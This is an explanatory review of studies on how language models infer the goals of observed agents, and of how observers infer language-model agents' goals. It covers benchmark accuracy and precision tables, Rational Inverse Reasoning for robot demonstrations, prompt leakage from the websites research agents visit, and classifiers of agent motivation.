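*Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on problems from the standard planning benchmark. The tests were zero-shot, meaning the models had no training for the task and saw no solved examples. Two were commercial models (GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's strongest model) and two were small open-weight models (GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen 3.5-9B).

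Each prompt contained a formal description of the possible actions, the objects and starting state, the candidate goals, and the observed actions in order. The model had to score every goal, with the scores adding up to 1, then list the goal or goals with the highest score and explain its answer. The problems came from four domains: stacking blocks, moving around a campus, delivering packages by truck, and running dock robots. As in the earlier benchmark tests, the missing actions could come from anywhere in the plan, an answer counted as accurate if it included the true goal, and precision was lower for answers that listed more goals. The comparison method was Pereira and colleagues' landmark counting.

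| Share of actions shown | Landmarks | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o | Qwen 3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% | 3% |
| Accuracy, 30% | 59% | 69% | 37% | 32% | 7% |
| Accuracy, 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% | 7% |
| Accuracy, 70% | 87% | 86% | 55% | 38% | 21% |
| Accuracy, 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% | 25% |
| Precision, 10% | 39% | 28% | 15% | 16% | 3% |
| Precision, 50% | 64% | 54% | 32% | 23% | 6% |
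| Precision, 100% | 89% | 94% | 66% | 32% | 24% |

The models' accuracy with 10% of the actions comes largely from listing many goals. GPT-OSS-20B returned 4.9 goals on average and GPT-4o returned 4.1, while the landmark method returned 1.3. In block stacking, GPT-4o included the true goal 44% of the time, but it returned about 5 of the 20 candidates, and 5 random picks would include the true goal 25% of the time. Over all the problems, the precision of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 was only slightly better than the roughly 10% expected from guessing a single goal. Qwen often returned no answer.

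If a model uses the observations, its accuracy should rise as it is given more of them. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy does rise, while GPT-5.4's drops at first and then rises, and GPT-4o's ends where it began. Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on background knowledge about likely goals instead of the evidence.

That explanation is only partly convincing. GPT-4o's precision doubled as the observed share of the plan rose from 10% to 100%, because it returned fewer goals without losing the true one more often, so it must have used some of the evidence. Background knowledge is also little help in block stacking, where the goals are stacks that spell words such as CASH or RAW. GPT-4o may simply have been bad at keeping track of the blocks. Its explanations often contradicted its scores, and it tended to favour the first goal on the list. With the dock robots, its precision was 13% even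 when it was given complete plans averaging 52 actions, about the same as guessing. A prompt with no actions would show directly how much a model relies on background knowledge. Another option is to replace the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, a test that Gusmão and colleagues leave for future work.

The prompt also didn't mention that some actions were missing, so an agent could appear to put down a block it had never picked up. GPT-5.4 sometimes reasoned around such gaps, but GPT-OSS-20B once gave every goal the same score because of them, and Qwen sometimes classed the sequence as impossible. Complete plans have no gaps, and they end with the goal achieved, so a model can find the goal by working out the final state. This makes the task easier, which probably explains part of the improvement at 100%.

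GPT-OSS-20B may have done best because it worked through each problem before answering. It generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per problem, compared with about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,200 for GPT-5.4. In its explanations, it typically worked out which facts were true after the observed actions and counted how many of them each goal required. This resembles the landmark method, but it can fail when the agent is halfway through its plan, because the model may mistake a temporary arrangement of blocks for the final one.

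### When background knowledge replaces observation

The two-goal grid shows how much background knowledge can help and whom it harms. Suppose 95% of agents are heading for B. One observer knows this, and another thinks A and B are equally likely. Both assume that agents heading for B are equally likely to move right or up, and both name the goal that is more probable given the steps they have seen.

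| Steps seen | Errors without the knowledge | Errors with it | A-bound agents misjudged with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | all |
| 1 | 47.5% | 5% | all |
| 3 | 11.9% | 5% | all |
| 5 | 3.0% | 3.0% | none |

The knowledge prevents most errors at the start but none by the fifth step. Until then, the observer with this knowledge misjudges every agent heading for A, while the observer without it judges all of them correctly from the first step. This failure would barely affect the results of a test on typical agents, because few of them go to A.

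The informed observer also needs correct knowledge. If half the agents now go to A and the observer still expects 5%, it will be wrong half the time until the fifth step. A language model may make the same mistake when it observes someone whose aims are rare in its training text.

### Proposing intentions as programs

In the benchmark, the language models had a list containing the true goal. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, use a model to produce the list. They want a robot to learn a task from one to three demonstrations and then do it in a different room with different objects. They represent the demonstrator's intention as a short Python program that takes a scene and returns goals, their order, and constraints. For example, a program might find all the utensils and require the robot to put them upright in a pot in order of size.

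Rational Inverse Reasoning (RIR) infers the program as follows:

1. It converts each demonstration into a record of the objects and how they move.
2. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, proposes a set of programs.
3. A robot planner works out how someone with each intention could have acted in the same scene, and scores how well the intention explains what the demonstrator did.
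4. Bayes' rule turns the scores into probabilities.
5. The vision-language model receives the scores and information about what went wrong, then revises the set. After several rounds, RIR picks the most probable program.

If $E$ is a program, $D$ is the set of demonstrations, and $\tau_k$ is the demonstration that starts from scene $x_k$, the calculation is

$$P(E \mid D) \propto P(E) \prod_k P(\tau_k \mid x_k, E)$$

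The prior $P(E)$ comes mainly from the vision-language model, which tends to propose sensible human intentions. The likelihood assumes that the demonstrator is noisily rational in choosing a strategy, such as which object to move first, and then in choosing how to carry it out.

RIR can't compute this likelihood exactly, so it samples many grasps and paths for each strategy. It assigns higher probability to strategies that work reliably and have a low cost. With a reliability parameter of 1, a strategy that has a cost of 3 but works in only one of ten samples has an effective cost of $3 + \ln 10$, or about 5.3, so it is less probable than a strategy that always works at a cost of 4.

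The likelihood also favours intentions that explain details. Suppose someone moves a mug onto a coaster and keeps it upright the whole way. If only 5% of the easy ways to move the mug would keep it upright, the demonstration is about 20 times as probable when keeping it upright was part of the intention. Three such demonstrations would make the ratio 8,000, so a few examples can be enough to identify the intention.

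Zandonati and colleagues tested RIR on 35 simulated tasks of moving shapes around a tabletop. The baseline used the same kind of vision-language model, which could revise its own programs but did not receive the planner's scores. The table gives the percentage of new scenes in which a plan based on the inferred program accomplished the true task.

| Tasks and demonstrations | RIR | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
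| Spatial tasks, one demonstration | 30.4 | 18.7 |
| Spatial tasks, three demonstrations | 58.9 | 22.4 |
| Tasks with added conditions or counting, three demonstrations | 24.0 | 14.5 |

The planner's scores helped most when there were three demonstrations to check. The difference in the last row is about 1.6 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. With three demonstrations, RIR also identified the intended program more often than people who had seen one demonstration.

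On a real robot arm, RIR inferred the correct program from one demonstration in three out of four tasks, while the baselines never did. Plans based on its programs succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Without the planner's scores, the success rate after three demonstrations fell to 10%.

These demonstrations were few but complete. RIR assigns zero likelihood to any program whose requirements the demonstration doesn't satisfy. If someone wants two utensils in the pot and the recording stops after the first, RIR rules out the true intention and may infer that the person wanted to move just one. To recognise goals from a short trajectory, it would need a likelihood for unfinished plans, like the one in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' inverse plan search.

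RIR doesn't need a list of goals from its user, but the vision-language model has to propose the right one. If it never does, Bayes' rule divides all the probability among wrong programs. The planner's feedback can help repair a program that is nearly right, but it can't score an intention that the model hasn't proposed. A model is least likely to propose unusual intentions, so background knowledge can exclude the true goal before the observer considers any evidence.

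Language models may fail to name a goal without a list of possible goals, even when they see the complete behaviour. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026), in *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, simulated people who had told a robot only part of what they wanted. They gave language models the person's full plan, the person's mistaken beliefs about the starting state, and the part of the goal that the robot knew. They set the true goals themselves, and each goal consisted of two to six facts. Qwen3.5-27B did best in their main comparison. Across five planning domains, it found 72% to 88% of the goal facts, including those the robot already knew, but it named the complete goal with no extra facts in only 12% to 52% of problems.

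Identifying the goal is difficult because a plan makes many facts true, and the person may want only some of them. If a delivery leaves a truck at the depot, the truck's location might be part of the goal or just a side effect. A final state with 20 facts has more than a million subsets. Sikes and Sreedharan found that letting the model ask a simulated person questions greatly improved its answers in some domains.

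### Inferring what language-model agents were told to do

An agent run by a language model usually receives its objective in a prompt, so researchers can compare an observer's guess with that prompt. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) did this in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* with agents that search the web to answer a question. The observer, GPT-4o, tried to reconstruct the question using only the names of the websites an agent had visited and five examples from other searches.

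Jeong and colleagues also hid some of the websites to simulate gaps in what a network operator can see. The table gives their results for 20 test questions, on which agents visited about 70 websites on average. GPT-4 rated how closely the reconstructed question matched the original in kind of task and subject, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Websites shown | Approximate number | Same task | Same subject |
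|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 40% | 28 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 20% | 14 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 5% | 3 or 4 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 2% | 1 or 2 | 0.35 | 0.28 |

The scores barely fall until fewer than 14 websites are visible, probably because many of the visits are redundant. Background knowledge is very useful, since the name of a clinic or a visa office suggests a purpose, unlike a step to the right on a grid. But the observer identified the kind of task much better than the exact subject. The lowest scores are hard to interpret without knowing what a guess based on no websites would score.

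An agent may not follow its instructions consistently, so the prompt isn't always a reliable label for the agent's goal. In *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, Starace and Soule (2025) therefore discarded episodes in which agents acted out of character. They had Llama 3.1-8B play characters exploring a grid, each with one of four motivations (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral outlooks, such as "lawful good". Classifiers trained on thousands of episodes identified the motivation 98% to 100% of the time but the moral outlook only 34% of the time, where guessing would score 11%. Characters with different outlooks often did the same thing, such as helping someone.

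These episodes averaged about 90 recorded steps, so the near-perfect score doesn't measure accuracy from only a few steps. The filtering also removed the agents whose behaviour fitted their instructions least. The classifiers saw text as well as actions, including characters' questions, which could make a motivation almost explicit, as when a character asks what a sceptre is worth.

Other studies infer how a language-model agent behaves without establishing its goals. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers on four textbook strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or defect, then applied the best classifier to ten-round games between language models. Nobody had assigned those models a strategy, so there was no true label to check against. Different strategies can also produce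 identical moves. For example, a player that always cooperates and one that copies its opponent's last move make the same ten choices against an opponent that always cooperates.

In *RevengeBench* (2026), language models observe a hidden player and try to write a program that reproduces its behaviour. Twelve models closed 34% to 72% of the gap between random play and the hidden player's policy. The models could design opponents to test the player, which a passive observer can't do. The score measures how well they copied the player's behaviour, not whether they identified its goal.

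Inverse reinforcement learning has trouble with language-model agents even when the goal is simple. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, recorded 200 trajectories of gpt-oss-20b on a grid where it had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a marked square. They assumed noisily rational choice and inferred a value for each state from the agent's actions and internal activations. In held-out tests, these values predicted 45% of the agent's actions when it could reason first and 29% when it could not, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four moves. The same method worked much better on an optimal planner, so the features alone do not explain the poor predictions. In three examples, the agent correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into it anyway. An observer who expects an agent's errors to be sensible could easily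 mistake such a step for evidence of a different goal.

A classifier trained on one model's behaviour may also fail on another's. Starace and Soule applied their classifiers, without retraining, to characters played by three other models. Accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 59–64% for motivation, and to 11–22% for moral outlook. The moral outlook classifier labelled 99% of the episodes played by the larger Llama 3.3-70B "lawful good", although a blind judge found that this model played its characters as faithfully as the others did.
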